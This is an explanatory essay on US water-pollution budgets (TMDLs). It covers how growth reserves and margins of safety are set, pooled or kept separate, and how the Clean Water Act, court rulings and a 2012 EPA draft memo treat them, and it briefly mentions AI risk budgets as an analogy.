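# Growth reserves and uncertainty margins in pollution and risk budgets

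## Pollutant budgets and the two amounts they hold back

A total maximum daily load (TMDL) is a pollution budget for a river, lake or other water body in the United States. The term also refers to the document that sets the budget. A TMDL caps the amount of one pollutant that may enter the water and divides that amount among the pollutant's sources, such as sewage plants, factories, farms, city streets and the natural background. The Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, requires states to prepare TMDLs for waters that fail their quality standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews each TMDL and writes a replacement if it disapproves. The country had about 65,000 TMDLs by late 2013, according to EPA's *Water Quality Standards Handbook* (2015).

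A regulator who writes such a budget has two reasons not to allocate all of it. Towns grow and new factories open, so the regulator may keep back a growth reserve for new or expanding sources (TMDL documents call this reserve capacity). The estimates behind the budget may also be wrong, so the regulator keeps back a margin of safety. Both can appear in the budget as kilograms that nobody yet has permission to discharge, so it is easy to use one for the other's purpose. A risk budget sets a ceiling on total risk, such as a yearly probability of catastrophe, and divides it among the activities that create the risk. Anyone who drew up a risk budget for advanced AI would likewise have to decide whether to combine the reserve for new systems with the margin for bad estimates or keep them separate.

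### From a standard to a set of allocations

A pollutant budget starts from a water quality standard. A state decides what a water body is for, such as recreation or fish spawning, and adopts criteria to protect that use, for example a maximum phosphorus concentration. It monitors its waters, lists those that fall short, and ranks them by how polluted they are and what people use them for. EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* describes five steps for a listed water. The state picks the pollutant, estimates how much of it the water can take, estimates how much is coming in from all sources, calculates the necessary reduction, and divides the allowable amount among the sources.

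A water body's loading capacity is the most pollutant it can receive and still meet the standard. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency, in *Margin of safety* (2017), gives the basic calculation for a numeric standard as the standard times the river's flow under critical conditions, meaning those in which the pollutant does the most harm. These conditions vary from case to case. Werbach (2010), in *Third Party TMDLs*, a slide presentation from EPA's Region 5 office, gave storms and the spring run-off as examples. For a pipe that discharges at a steady rate, critical conditions usually occur at low flow, when the river dilutes the pollutant least.

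The loading capacity is an estimate, and some estimates are much better than others. In 1991 EPA considered its models of oxygen depletion and nutrient enrichment well validated, with known levels of uncertainty. It had less confidence in models for urban stormwater and for pollutants that move through sediment and build up in living things. EPA's *Guidance for Water Quality-based Decisions* (1991) called for larger margins of safety and extra monitoring in those cases.

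The inventory of sources is just as uneven. A sewage plant has an outfall, a permit and a duty to report its discharges. For sources with none of these, such as fields, federal regulations allow estimates that are little better than "gross allotments".

An allocation is the share of the budget that the regulator assigns to a named source or group of sources. Some shares are very small. Werbach reproduced a phosphorus table from the TMDL for Toussaint Creek in Ohio, which gives the village of Genoa's sewage plant 2.57 kg a day, the Blue Moon Motel 0.022 kg and an elementary school 0.019 kg. For point sources, the permit writer turns the allocation into a discharge limit. Farm run-off and other nonpoint sources have no federal permit, so their reductions depend on state and local programmes. EPA therefore wanted assurance that nonpoint sources such as farms would deliver a reduction before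 a state relied on it to give a treatment plant a larger share.

### The equation

Written out in full, the budget is:

TMDL = point-source allocations + nonpoint-source allocations + margin of safety + growth reserve

EPA's 2012 draft memorandum, *Considerations for Revising and Withdrawing TMDLs*, includes all four terms, with the condition that their sum must not exceed the loading capacity. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Overview of TMDLs* has the same equation. EPA's overview page leaves out the reserve. A state may omit the reserve, but the law requires a margin of safety in every TMDL.

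Point-source allocations ("wasteload allocations" in the regulations) go to sources that need a federal discharge permit: sewage plants, factories, large feedlots and some storm drains. Nonpoint-source allocations ("load allocations") cover everything else, including farm run-off, fallout from the air and the naturally occurring pollutant.

The Clean Water Act requires a margin of safety to cover "any lack of knowledge concerning the relationship between effluent limitations and water quality", and the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) repeats the requirement. Minnesota's agency describes this as uncertainty about the loads coming in and how the water responds to them. The margin can be a stated amount, which the regulator sets aside before dividing up the rest, or it can consist of cautious assumptions in the calculation, such as an unusually low river flow. Only a stated amount can be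 visibly used up, because a cautious assumption has no line of its own in the budget.

The Oregon Administrative Rules, in *Establishing Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*, describe the growth reserve as an allocation for future growth and for new or expanded sources, and let the state reserve nothing if it explains why. The Wisconsin Administrative Code limits the reserve to point sources. Regulators can also leave room for growth in the other allocations. The federal definitions of both kinds of allocation mention "future" sources, and a regulator can give a half-used sewage plant an allocation that matches its full design flow. Werbach similarly recommended that if a facility is known to be expanding, regulators use the expanded load from the start to avoid having to modify the budget later.

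### An example river

Suppose a river has a phosphorus limit of 0.1 milligrams per litre and a critical low flow of 11.6 cubic metres a second, or about a billion litres a day. Its loading capacity is then about 100 kg a day. The state allocates 30 kg to point sources and 50 kg to nonpoint sources, and holds back 10 kg as a growth reserve and 10 kg as a stated margin of safety. Suppose also that the known sources discharge exactly their allocations, so the river should be carrying 80 kg a day.

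The river is invented, but its margin of a tenth is realistic. Minnesota has traditionally used 10%, although its agency concedes that the figure is hard to justify scientifically without a proper statistical analysis. Werbach's worked example set aside 15 lb out of 100 as a margin and had no growth reserve.

Without the growth reserve and the uncertainty margin, existing sources could discharge 100 kg a day, so the two amounts together require those sources to cut their discharges by an extra 20 kg a day. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency worried that, in a poorly understood water body, a margin large enough to reflect the uncertainty could make the remaining allocations impractical to meet, and that the waters with the least information would face the strictest controls. Dischargers, and the officials who have to deal with them, therefore always have a reason to look for spare kilograms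 in the amounts held back.

### What can go wrong with the 80

The figure of 80 kg can fail in three ways, and they call for different responses.

In the simplest case, a new source arrives, such as a food-processing plant that applies for a permit to discharge 6 kg a day. The growth reserve exists for this, so the state makes a draw on it, which is a decision to assign part of a held-back amount to a source. The river will carry 6 kg a day more than before, but the budget already includes that amount, and the margin of safety is unchanged. Without a reserve, the state would have to take the 6 kg from the existing sources' shares. EPA's memorandum describes a state in this position that raises the point-source share and lowers the nonpoint share to make room for a new sewage plant.

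The true capacity may also be below 100 kg. If better gauging puts the critical low flow at 10.4 cubic metres a second, the capacity is about 90 kg and was all along. The margin of safety is meant to cover this kind of error in the estimate, and here it is just large enough, because 80 kg of allocations and a fully used growth reserve add up to 90 kg. If the capacity were 85 kg, the river would still meet its standard today, but it would fail once growth had used more than half of the reserve.

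The last possibility is an uncounted source, which the state missed or underestimated when it set the budget. A survey crew finds old septic systems leaking 6 kg a day into a tributary. The river has been carrying 86 kg a day while the budget showed 80.

The table shows what each event does to the budget, in kilograms a day, depending on which amount the state charges.

| Event | Allocated | Growth reserve | Margin of safety |
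| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget as first written | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| New 6 kg source, charged to the reserve | 86 | 4 | 10 |
| Capacity turns out to be 90, charged to the margin | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Uncounted 6 kg source, charged to the margin | 86 | 10 | 4 |
| Uncounted 6 kg source, charged to the reserve | 86 | 4 | 10 |

Uncounted sources are hard to classify because they resemble both of the other cases. Like the food plant, the septic systems discharge a real 6 kg that has no allocation and now needs one. But as with the gauging error, the state's estimate was wrong, and nobody decided to add anything to the river. If the cause determines how to classify them, the margin of safety should cover them, and Minnesota's reading of the margin, which includes uncertainty about incoming loads, supports that. However, a footnote in EPA's 2012 memorandum suggests that a reserve may be particularly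 relevant where unknown sources of a pollutant exist when the state writes the TMDL. It gives PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, as the example.

If the state counts the septic systems against the growth reserve, the river keeps its full margin, but the next factory has only 4 kg available instead of 10. If the state counts them against the margin, the factory still has 10 kg available, but only 4 kg is left to cover every other mistake in the budget. If the capacity then also turned out to be 90 kg, the 86 kg already in the river would fit, but only 4 of the 10 kg promised to growth would. The state could instead get the septic systems repaired, or cut other sources by 6 kg, and return to 80 kg. In that case, the margin would have been needed only temporarily, to keep the river within its standard during the years when nobody knew about the leak.

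To tell an uncounted source from a new one, the state needs a dated inventory of what was in the watershed when it set the budget. Without one, it may be impossible to show whether a leaking system predates the budget.

### Decisions and knowledge

A growth reserve is meant to be used up, so if the example river's reserve reaches zero after twenty years of permits, the budget has worked as planned. EPA asked states to describe in advance how they expect to allocate the reserve, and to track it so that they do not allocate more than it holds. Under the same draft memorandum, drawing on the reserve requires only notice to EPA, while changing the margin counts as a revision that EPA must approve.

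According to Werbach's slide, a margin of safety "can't be used later", and he added that it does not equal future growth. The size of the margin can still change, however. River Network, a US conservation group, describes a phased TMDL that starts with plenty of margin, which the state can "gradually reduce" in a second round as it establishes more accuracy (River Network (2020) treats all TMDLs as phased in this sense). EPA set out the same approach in 1991: impose limits based on the available data, schedule monitoring, and recalculate if the results warrant it. Minnesota's agency likewise expects a more detailed analysis to allow a smaller margin.

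A decision to admit a source should lower the growth reserve and leave the margin unchanged. The margin should change only when somebody has learned something about the river or its sources, so a factory's application is no reason to cut it. If five years of monitoring justify reducing the margin from 10 kg to 5 kg, the state can move the freed 5 kg to the growth reserve, and may later allocate it to a factory.

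The state has to estimate the margin again after finding an uncounted source, because the discovery can also increase the margin needed. Subtracting the septic systems' 6 kg from the margin assumes that finding them removed 6 kg of uncertainty, but it may have removed less. Finding one missed group of septic systems is some evidence that the original inventory was poor and that there are others, in which case the river might now need a margin of more than 10 kg.

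Some practitioners do not keep the two amounts separate. Crumpacker and Butkus (2009), in *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety*, reviewed TMDLs from several states and wrote that a stated margin can also include reserve capacity, either for unknown population growth or for the effects of climate change on water quality. Population growth brings new sources, while climate change could lower the loading capacity, for example by reducing low flows. A budget that holds back one amount for both growth and uncertainty has a merged pool. On the example river, this would be a single entry of 20 kg. After the food plant's permit, the entry would be 14 kg, and nobody could tell how much of that was left to cover mistakes.

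## What merging the two amounts does to safety

When the state signs the budget, a single entry of 20 kg protects the example river as well as two entries of 10 kg, because in both cases the known sources discharge 80 kg a day into a river that can probably take 100. The protection differs later, when applicants request allocations and the state decides how much to grant them.

Putting numbers on the difference takes one more assumption about this invented river. Suppose the estimate of 100 kg is unbiased but imprecise, so that the true capacity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 kg and a standard deviation of 6 kg. There is then about a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies between 94 and 106 kg. For a load of L kg a day:

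chance that the load exceeds capacity = Φ((L − 100) / 6)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a load of 90 kg, the term in brackets is −1.67 and the chance is 4.8%. The 6 kg figure is illustrative, and so are all the probabilities calculated from it.

### How growth wears the protection away

| Load (kg a day) | How the river got there | Chance that load exceeds capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
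| 80 | Budget as first written | 0.04% |
| 86 | One 6 kg plant has opened | 1% |
| 90 | Growth has used its whole reserve | 5% |
| 96 | Growth has also taken 6 kg of the margin | 25% |
| 100 | Growth has taken the whole margin | 50% |

Using the growth reserve as intended raises the load from 80 to 90 kg and multiplies the chance of failure by more than a hundred, from 0.04% to 5%. Until somebody draws on it, the reserve acts as a second margin of safety, but the state has already promised to give it away. The 5% is therefore a fairer measure of how safe the budget is than the 0.04%. Several years of clean monitoring results at 80 kg are also weak evidence that the margin is big enough, because the state was already 99.96% sure that the river could take 80 kg.

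Beyond 90 kg, further growth sharply raises the chance of failure. A 6 kg plant adds about one percentage point if it arrives when the load is 80 kg, 20 points at 90 kg, and 34 points at 94 kg, though its application looks the same each time. In a merged pool, three such plants reduce the entry from 20 kg to 2 kg, and the entry doesn't show when the permits began using up the safety margin. The chance of failure is then 37%, with 2 kg still listed as available.

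These percentages describe the state's uncertainty about the example river's one true capacity, not how often bad years occur. A 5% figure is the chance that the state has overcommitted the river. If it has, the river will miss its standard whenever the critical low flow returns.

### When the state finds a source it had missed

Suppose someone now discovers the leaking septic systems. With 86 kg a day in the river, the chance of failure was about 1% all along. Suppose also that nobody can repair the systems soon, and the state has to find room in the budget for their pollution.

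If the state charges them to the growth reserve, 4 kg remains. The state grants that 4 kg to new sources and stops. The load ends at 90 kg and the chance of failure at 5%, as in the original plan, but the state has 6 kg less room for growth.

If the septic systems' 6 kg comes out of the margin instead, the full 10 kg remains available for growth. Once growth uses it, the load reaches 96 kg and the chance of failure is about 25%. A merged pool can be worse, because the septic systems take 6 kg and applicants may take the remaining 14 kg. The load then reaches 100 kg, and the chance of failure is 50%.

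Using the uncertainty margin for growth reduces safety, whereas using the growth reserve to cover uncertainty usually reduces only the room for growth. Lost room for growth is also much easier to notice. A factory owner whose application fails knows about it at once and can complain to the state or pay for reductions elsewhere, but a river with a 25% chance of failure looks just like a river with a 5% chance until a dry summer. Refusing an applicant can sometimes reduce safety too, for instance if the applicant is a sewage plant that would replace leaking septic systems.

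The growth reserve can cover a missed source only while some of the reserve is unused. If the survey crew finds the source after the state has permitted all 10 kg of growth, the river is already at 96 kg, and the state must make repairs, cut pollution or accept the higher risk. A state with a poor inventory of sources gains some protection by permitting growth slowly.

The discovery may also lead the state to doubt the rest of its inventory. Suppose this doubt raises the standard deviation of the gap between load and capacity from 6 kg to 8 kg. A load of 90 kg then has an 11% chance of failure. To bring that chance back to 5%, the state would have to limit the load to about 87 kg, which leaves room for less than 1 kg of growth.

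### Choosing a margin from a chance of success

The example river's margin of 10 kg was a round number, as real margins often are. According to Zhang and Yu's *Applying the First-Order Error Analysis in Determining the Margin of Safety* (2004), regulators typically picked 5–10% of the load by subjective judgement. Werbach reported stated margins from 5% of the loading capacity to over 40%. In 2001 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that EPA end the arbitrary selection of margins and require an uncertainty analysis instead. Engineers have published several methods for this analysis. In most of them, the regulator chooses how sure to be that the water will meet its standard, and that choice determines the margin.

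In the simplest version, the water-quality modeller Kenneth Reckhow (2013) suggested in *Should TMDL Modeling Include Uncertainty Analysis?* setting the margin as a multiple of the forecast's uncertainty, with a larger multiplier where decision makers are more averse to failure. On the example river, 90% confidence requires a multiplier of 1.28 and a margin of 7.7 kg, 95% requires 1.645 and 9.9 kg, and 99% requires 2.33 and 14 kg. The river's 10 kg margin therefore provides 95% confidence, provided the state measures it from the load after growth.

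Someone has to choose the 95%, because no calculation can supply it. Dilks and Freedman (2004), in *Improved Consideration of the Margin of Safety in Total Maximum Daily Load Development*, made that choice the first step of their method and said that it needs input from policy makers. The analyst then decides whether to provide the margin explicitly or implicitly, with guidance on working out how much protection a set of cautious assumptions actually gives. Finally, the analyst checks whether the result can be implemented. If the margin is impractically large, the answer may be adaptive management, as in a phased TMDL. Dilks and Freedman named three obstacles to doing this rigorously: little practical experience in defining the uncertainty, no policy on how much protection a margin should give, and data so poor that the calculated margin is unworkable.

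The missing policy matters most when the growth reserve and uncertainty margin are merged. If no written policy requires the river to have a 95% chance of meeting its standard, a permit officer can grant 6 kg from the margin and lower that chance to 75% without breaking any stated target.

#### Estimating the spread

Most of the technical work goes into the standard deviation, which the example simply assumed. First-order error analysis, the method that Zhang and Yu used, approximates the variance of a model's output by adding up the contributions of its inputs:

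variance of output ≈ sum over inputs of (sensitivity to the input)² × (variance of the input)

This form treats the inputs as independent and usefully ranks them by how much each adds to the uncertainty. For a nitrate budget on Muddy Creek and Dry River in Virginia, rainfall was by far the largest source. Hantush (2009), in *Estimation of TMDLs and Margin of Safety under Conditions of Uncertainty*, tested the approximation on a hypothetical lake against Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. Camacho, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *A framework for uncertainty and risk analysis in Total Maximum Daily Load*, set an acceptable probability of violating the standard and solved for the budget that gives it, which also determines the margin. They used Sawgrass Lake in Florida as a real case.

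More study can reduce the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, but not the uncertainty that comes from natural variability. Mishra, Ahmadisharaf and colleagues (2019) separated the two in a bacteria model of Mossy Creek, Virginia, in *Two-Phase Monte Carlo Simulation for Partitioning the Effects of Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainty*. They drew one set of values for the poorly known parameters, ran the model repeatedly while varying the naturally variable one, then repeated the process with new sets. Cattle defecating directly into the stream contributed more to the uncertainty from lack of knowledge than runoff from cropland did. A state that hopes to release some of its margin for growth after a few years of monitoring can therefore count only on the part that covers lack of knowledge.

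#### What the methods find when applied

Real spreads may be much wider than 6%. Sexton, Shirmohammadi and colleagues (2011), in *A stochastic method to characterize model uncertainty for a nutrient TMDL*, modelled nitrate in a Maryland water body. A 20% cut, to 9.9 kg of nitrogen a day, met the standard with only 37.5% confidence. A 30% cut, to 8.6 kg, raised that to 75%. They took the difference of 1.3 kg as the margin, which was 10% of the original load, about what a regulator might have picked by habit. If a new source used up that margin, confidence would return to 37.5%, provided the source's nitrate behaved like the nitrate in the model.

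If the errors in that case are roughly normal, the two confidence levels imply a standard deviation of about 14% of the load the water could take, though this is a rough inference from two points. If the example river has a standard deviation of 14 kg, its chance of failure is 8% at a load of 80 kg, 24% at 90 kg and 39% at 96 kg. Using the growth reserve alone then reduces safety far more than the earlier table suggests, and a 10 kg margin falls well short of 95% protection.

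*Risk-Based TMDLs in Pathogen-Impaired Waters* (Chin, 2009) reviewed methods in eight southeastern states and found that the adopted cuts mostly had less than a 50% chance of meeting the standard. On the example river, that would mean allowing more than 100 kg from the start. *Risk-Based Margins of Safety for Phosphorus TMDLs in Lakes* (Langseth and Brown, 2010) calculated margins for Massachusetts phosphorus budgets at specified levels of risk, and these differed widely from the margins in the budgets. Even a carefully calculated margin usually covers only the error between the pollutant load and the numeric criterion. *Uncertainty Between the Criterion and the Designated Use* (Reckhow, Stow and Borsuk, 2002) pointed out that the criterion is a proxy for the use it protects, and that the margin does not cover the error between the two.

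Practice has been slow to change. Mishra and colleagues wrote that budgets still relied on margins without adequately considering uncertainty. Reckhow attributes this partly to clients. As a young scientist, he persuaded his colleagues to include an uncertainty analysis in a consulting proposal in New Hampshire. The client first asked what was wrong with the team's model, since the previous consultants had not mentioned any uncertainty.

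#### Where growth goes missing

This literature contains very little about growth. Neither Reckhow's essay nor the abstracts of the methods papers mention growth or reserve capacity. Crumpacker and Butkus, who reviewed practice, mention growth only to say that a stated margin can include it.

The omission is risky because a margin depends on which load the analyst subtracts from the capacity. Langseth and Brown took their definition from structural engineering, where the margin is the expected capacity minus the expected load, and the designer chooses it to give an acceptable risk of failure over a design period. The margin on the example river is 20 kg today and 10 kg once the growth reserve is used. Because 95% protection needs only 9.9 kg, an analyst who used today's load would report about 10 kg to spare, but that 10 kg is the growth reserve. If the state released it as surplus margin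 and also honoured the growth reserve, it would grant the same 10 kg twice, and the load would reach 100 kg. Using the load expected at the end of the design period, including all promised growth, avoids this mistake.

In Zhang and Yu's tests, the margin had to be larger when nonpoint sources supplied a bigger share of the total cut. A state that makes room for a factory by demanding deeper cuts from farms may therefore need a larger margin, even though the planned total load has not changed.

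### The case for one pool

A reasonable statistical argument supports merging the growth reserve and the uncertainty margin. A state is uncertain about both future growth and the true capacity, but both are unlikely to turn out worse than expected at the same time, so holding a full reserve against each probably sets aside more than the state needs.

Suppose that the growth needed over the planning period has a mean of 6 kg and a standard deviation of 3 kg, and that the error in the capacity estimate is independent of it, with the same standard deviation of 6 kg as before. To be 95% sure of covering each one separately, the state needs:

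growth reserve = 6 + 1.645 × 3 = 10.9 kg

margin of safety = 1.645 × 6 = 9.9 kg

The total is 20.8 kg. If one pool has to cover the sum of the two, the variances add and the standard deviation of the sum is √(3² + 6²) = 6.7 kg. The pool then needs:

merged pool = 6 + 1.645 × 6.7 = 17.0 kg

Merging saves 3.8 kg a day, almost a fifth of the amount held back. Existing dischargers would otherwise have to make that cut.

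The saving depends on growth and overestimated capacity being independent. Growth could easily come with lower capacity, for example if new residents draw drinking water from the river and reduce its low flow. With a correlation of 0.5 between growth and overestimated capacity, the pool needs 19.1 kg, and with a perfect correlation it needs the same 20.8 kg as the separate reserves. Wrongly assuming independence can also have the opposite effect. In *Bayesian Framework for Water Quality Model Uncertainty Estimation and Risk Management*, Hantush and Chaudhary (2014) found that ignoring how a model's parameters vary together could make the margin too large at low levels of risk.

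### Why the pool fails when growth is granted on request

Growth in a pollution budget is a series of decisions by the state, but the pooling calculation treats it as a random amount that averages 6 kg. If the state grants every application until the pool is empty, growth equals the size of the pool. The load then rises to 100 kg and the chance of failure to 50%, whatever the forecast was.

The table compares the two designs. The chances are those that apply once the state knows how much growth has occurred.

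| | Two reserves, 20.8 kg in total | One pool of 17.0 kg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load from existing sources | 79.2 kg | 83.0 kg |
| Chance of failure after 6 kg of growth | 0.7% | 3% |
| Chance of failure after 10.9 kg of growth | 5% | 15% |
| Chance of failure once growth has taken all it can | 5% | 50% |

Even if growth follows the forecast, the two designs offer different protection. The separate reserves keep the chance of failure at or below 5% however much growth applicants want, which is part of the benefit of their extra 3.8 kg. The pool keeps the chance at 5% only on average across the possible amounts of growth, and in a busy period it is three times as high.

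The gap widens over time, because a budget can stay in force long after its planning period ends while building continues. If a second period brings another 6 kg of expected growth, with the same spread, the pool's average chance of failure rises to about 23%. Under separate reserves, growth cannot exceed 10.9 kg, so the chance of failure stays at 5%.

The state also learns about the two claims on the pool in different ways. Applicants know how much they want and apply for it, but a modelling error may go unnoticed until a dry year or a better survey reveals it. A shared pool works well when every claim is known before the pool runs out, or when late claimants can recover something from early ones. Here, growth can use up the whole pool before anyone knows whether it was needed to cover an error in the capacity estimate. By then the factories are running, so the allocation is hard to take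 back.

It makes sense to set aside a fixed amount for model error and let growth adjust, because the state can limit growth by refusing permits but has no way to cap the error in its model. This is a reason not to pool the two amounts, even though uncertainty about growth is also a lack of knowledge.

Most of the saving is available without a merged pool. The state can use the joint calculation to choose a total of 17.0 kg, then divide it into separate lines of 10.9 kg for growth and 6.1 kg for the margin. The existing sources keep their extra 3.8 kg. If growth follows the forecast, the average chance of failure is just under 5%, as with the pool. But growth cannot take more than 10.9 kg, so the chance of failure cannot exceed 15%. If 15% is too high, the state needs the larger margin and has to give up the saving. Ahmadisharaf and Benham (2020), in *Risk-based decision making to evaluate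 pollutant reduction scenarios*, compared alternative allocations by how reliably they meet water-quality goals. A state could evaluate this choice in the same way by including scenarios in which growth has used its whole reserve.

A single pool could also work if the state changed when or how it grants growth. It could measure the capacity accurately before issuing permits, subtract the error it found, and offer only the remainder. With existing sources at 83 kg and a capacity that turned out to be 92, it would have 9 kg to offer. Alternatively, it could make allocations revocable, as one river commission's rules for oxygen-consuming waste, published by Justia, do. When the reserve in a zone is nearly used up, the commission sets aside a new one and redivides the rest of the capacity among the zone's dischargers. The new reserve comes out of existing dischargers' allocations, so no factory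 can be sure of keeping the allocation it was built on.

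## What laws, rules and official guidance say

Section 303(d) of the Clean Water Act requires an uncertainty margin in every TMDL but does not mention a growth reserve. The most detailed federal advice on how states may use the margin and the reserve is in a draft memo that EPA never finished. States have written their own rules, and Wisconsin's appear to let the growth reserve cover sources that the original budget missed.

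### The Act and the early rules

In 1972, Congress required a margin of safety in section 303(d)(1)(C) of the Clean Water Act to account for "any lack of knowledge" about how discharge limits affect water quality. It did not set a minimum size for the margin or a method for calculating it.

On a plain reading, that wording fits an uncounted source better than it fits growth, because the state knows who is applying for a new permit and how much they want to discharge.

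In 1987 Congress restricted the loosening of existing limits. If a river still fails its standard, a regulator may generally relax permit limits that come from a TMDL only if the relaxed limits, taken together, will "assure" that the river meets the standard. An existing factory that wanted part of the margin would have to meet this test. The test gives the margin limited protection, because a regulator who treats the example river's estimated capacity of 100 kg as exact could approve a load of 100 kg, even though the river would then have a 50% chance of failing its standard. The provision also covers only revised limits, so it does not apply to a new factory's first permit.

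EPA's rules of the mid-1970s separated growth from uncertainty more clearly than the rules now in force. Houck (1997), in *TMDLs, Are We There Yet?*, a history of section 303(d), linked the earlier rules to a 1975 court order that required EPA to speed up its planning. Each load allocation had to include an allowance for economic and population growth over at least five years and an "additional allowance" for the precision and validity of the method used. The size of the growth allowance depended on forecast growth, regardless of the model's quality.

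These rules had almost no budgets to apply to. The states' deadline for submitting TMDLs did not start to run until EPA published a final list of suitable pollutants. EPA did so only after another court order in 1978. Houck reports that even in 1989, Congress's auditors found that EPA's office for the Pacific Northwest and Alaska had approved one TMDL for 602 listed waters. So there is very little experience to show whether the two allowances would have stayed separate once applicants started asking for them.

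The definitions in EPA's 1985 consolidation of its rules still apply, and they make a growth reserve optional. They let a state assign an allocation to an "existing or future" source, so it can reserve part of the pollution budget for future sources or divide all of it among existing ones.

The same rules define a TMDL as the sum of the allocations to point sources, nonpoint sources and natural background. The margin is not an allocation. If the growth reserve counts as one, the example river's TMDL is 90 kg a day, excluding the 10 kg margin. Granting 6 kg from the margin is hard to do unnoticed because it raises the TMDL to 96 kg, whereas granting 6 kg from the reserve leaves it at 90 kg.

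In its 1991 guidance, however, EPA used a different equation:

TMDL = loading capacity = point-source allocations + nonpoint-source allocations + margin of safety

The equation puts the margin inside the total, so a state can cut the margin by 6 kg and raise an allocation by 6 kg without changing the 100 kg total. It also has no term for growth. EPA expected states to build the margin into cautious assumptions in most cases, and to add a stated amount only if those assumptions did not provide enough protection. A state that followed this advice could produce a budget that gave no number for either the margin or the room for growth, because the margin was in the model's assumptions and the room for growth was in the allocations.

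Officials also liked the margin because it let them act without waiting for better data. Houck quotes a planning chief in EPA's Pacific Northwest office who argued that a shortage of information was no reason to delay, since officials could "just add a margin of safety" and keep going.

In July 2000, EPA tried to make a growth allowance compulsory again. Its new rule would have required every TMDL to include a margin of safety and, separately, an allowance for reasonably foreseeable increases in pollutant loads. Congress barred EPA from spending money to implement the rule, and EPA withdrew it in 2003 before it took effect, so the 1985 definitions stayed in force.

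### How much justification a margin needs

The federal appeals court that covers New York considered the size of the margin in *NRDC v. Muszynski* (2001). The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had challenged EPA's approval of phosphorus budgets (TMDLs) for the reservoirs that supply New York City. New York State had estimated each reservoir's critical load, the most phosphorus it could receive without excessive algae growth, and typically set the TMDL at 90% of that. NRDC objected that no scientific or mathematical argument supported a 10% margin rather than any other.

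The court upheld the 10% margin. EPA had explained that it relied on professional judgement and the available data because no standard method existed for choosing a margin. The model's predictions closely matched the measured phosphorus, so EPA concluded that a larger margin was unnecessary. The judges conceded that this left EPA "an uncomfortable degree of discretion". But they thought demanding a rigorous method would be worse, because it would prevent EPA from acting on a clear danger whose size it could not calculate. They noted that EPA planned to revisit the margin as more data arrived.

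The model's "close calibration" was weaker evidence for the 10% margin than it sounds. New York accepted the model's results if the predicted phosphorus concentration was within 20% of the observed one, which is twice the margin. The actual match may have been much better, and an error in concentration does not translate exactly into an error in the allowable load. Still, New York also wanted the same 10% to cover yearly changes in water flow and in how the reservoirs responded to phosphorus. The ruling shows that a state can defend a 10% margin in court if it gives reasons, but it is poor evidence that 10% is enough.

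The margin also did not account for a large doubt about whether the phosphorus limit suited drinking water. New York based its limit of 20 micrograms per litre on surveys that asked lake users about algae and recreation, but these reservoirs supply drinking water, which the state admitted might need a different limit. The court accepted the figure anyway, partly because it was stricter than the 25 micrograms that EPA recommended for lakes and reservoirs.

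The judges wrote that NRDC's challenge would have been stronger if EPA had ignored a reliable and widely used method for setting margins. Engineers have since published many of the methods in the previous section, but few regulators use them. A future challenger would therefore probably find it easier to show that a method is reliable than that it is widely used.

The court discussed the margin only in terms of uncertainty and did not have to decide whether New York could later give part of it to a new source. The judges' reasoning would cause problems for a state that tried, because they accepted the 10% margin on evidence about a model's accuracy, and a new sewage plant would not make the model more accurate.

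### EPA's unfinished memo

By 2012, states increasingly wanted to change total maximum daily loads (TMDLs) that EPA had already approved, but neither the regulations nor existing guidance explained how. EPA drafted a memo that separated changes that should go to EPA for approval from those a state could make after notifying EPA.

| Change to an approved budget | What the 2012 draft asked for |
| --- | --- |
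| Use the growth reserve for a new or increased discharge | Notice to EPA |
| Move load from one treatment plant to another, with the point-source total unchanged | Notice to EPA |
| Move load from farms to treatment plants | EPA approval |
| Reduce the stated margin of safety | EPA approval |
| Relax a cautious assumption that provides the margin | EPA approval |
| Recalculate the loading capacity | EPA approval |

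A state seeking approval for a change would follow much the same process as for a new TMDL. EPA recommended that the state publish the proposed change and answer public comments before EPA decided. For a change that needed only notice, EPA recommended that the state write to EPA 30 days ahead. EPA would then reply if it thought the change needed approval after all.

The difference makes sense if the original budget kept the two amounts separate. EPA approved the growth reserve knowing that the state would hand it out, so drawing on it carries out the approved plan. The margin was part of EPA's judgement that the budget would protect the river, so reducing it requires a new judgement. A state also needs approval to reduce a margin that has no line of its own in the budget, for example by replacing an unusually low river flow in its calculation with an average one.

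A state could avoid some of this procedure by writing permission for future changes into a new TMDL. EPA offered sample wording that would let a state move load among point sources or among nonpoint sources. Each group's total and the loading capacity would stay fixed, so a state could not use the wording to turn part of the margin of safety into an allocation.

EPA was less precise about where the growth reserve belongs. A state could put it inside one plant's allocation, in the point-source or nonpoint total, or in the overall loading capacity. The choice affects who can use it. If a treatment plant's allocation matches its full design flow, the plant can increase its discharge up to that allocation, but a nearby factory cannot use the spare portion unless the state reassigns it.

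#### Unknown sources in the growth reserve

In the memo's footnote on unknown sources, EPA wrote that a growth reserve "may be particularly relevant" in such cases, which suggests that a reserve could cover these sources as well as future growth. EPA did not recommend a reserve for that purpose or explain what a state should do when it finds one of these sources.

If the state on the example river discovered the septic systems that leak 6 kg a day, it would need EPA approval to reduce the margin to make room for them, but it might need only a letter to count them against the growth reserve. However, the memo's list of changes that need no approval refers to using the reserve for "new or increased discharges", and a leak that predates the budget is neither new nor increased. The footnote suggests that EPA's staff would have allowed this use of the reserve anyway, though the memo doesn't settle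 the question.

If the simpler procedure does apply, it encourages the state to give up room for growth before reducing the safety margin, which is usually the better choice. But because it requires only a notice to EPA, the state could record the 6 kg and leave the margin at 10 kg without ever reconsidering whether that is still enough after the discovery. A full review would give EPA and the public a chance to raise that question.

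A reserve based on a forecast of new houses and factories includes nothing for old PCB deposits, so a state that expects to find such deposits has to make the reserve larger. It could add a separate line for unknown sources, which would show later officials how much of the total they could promise to developers. Without that line, the reserve becomes a single pool for growth and one kind of uncertainty, although the full margin still covers the other kinds.

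#### What became of the draft

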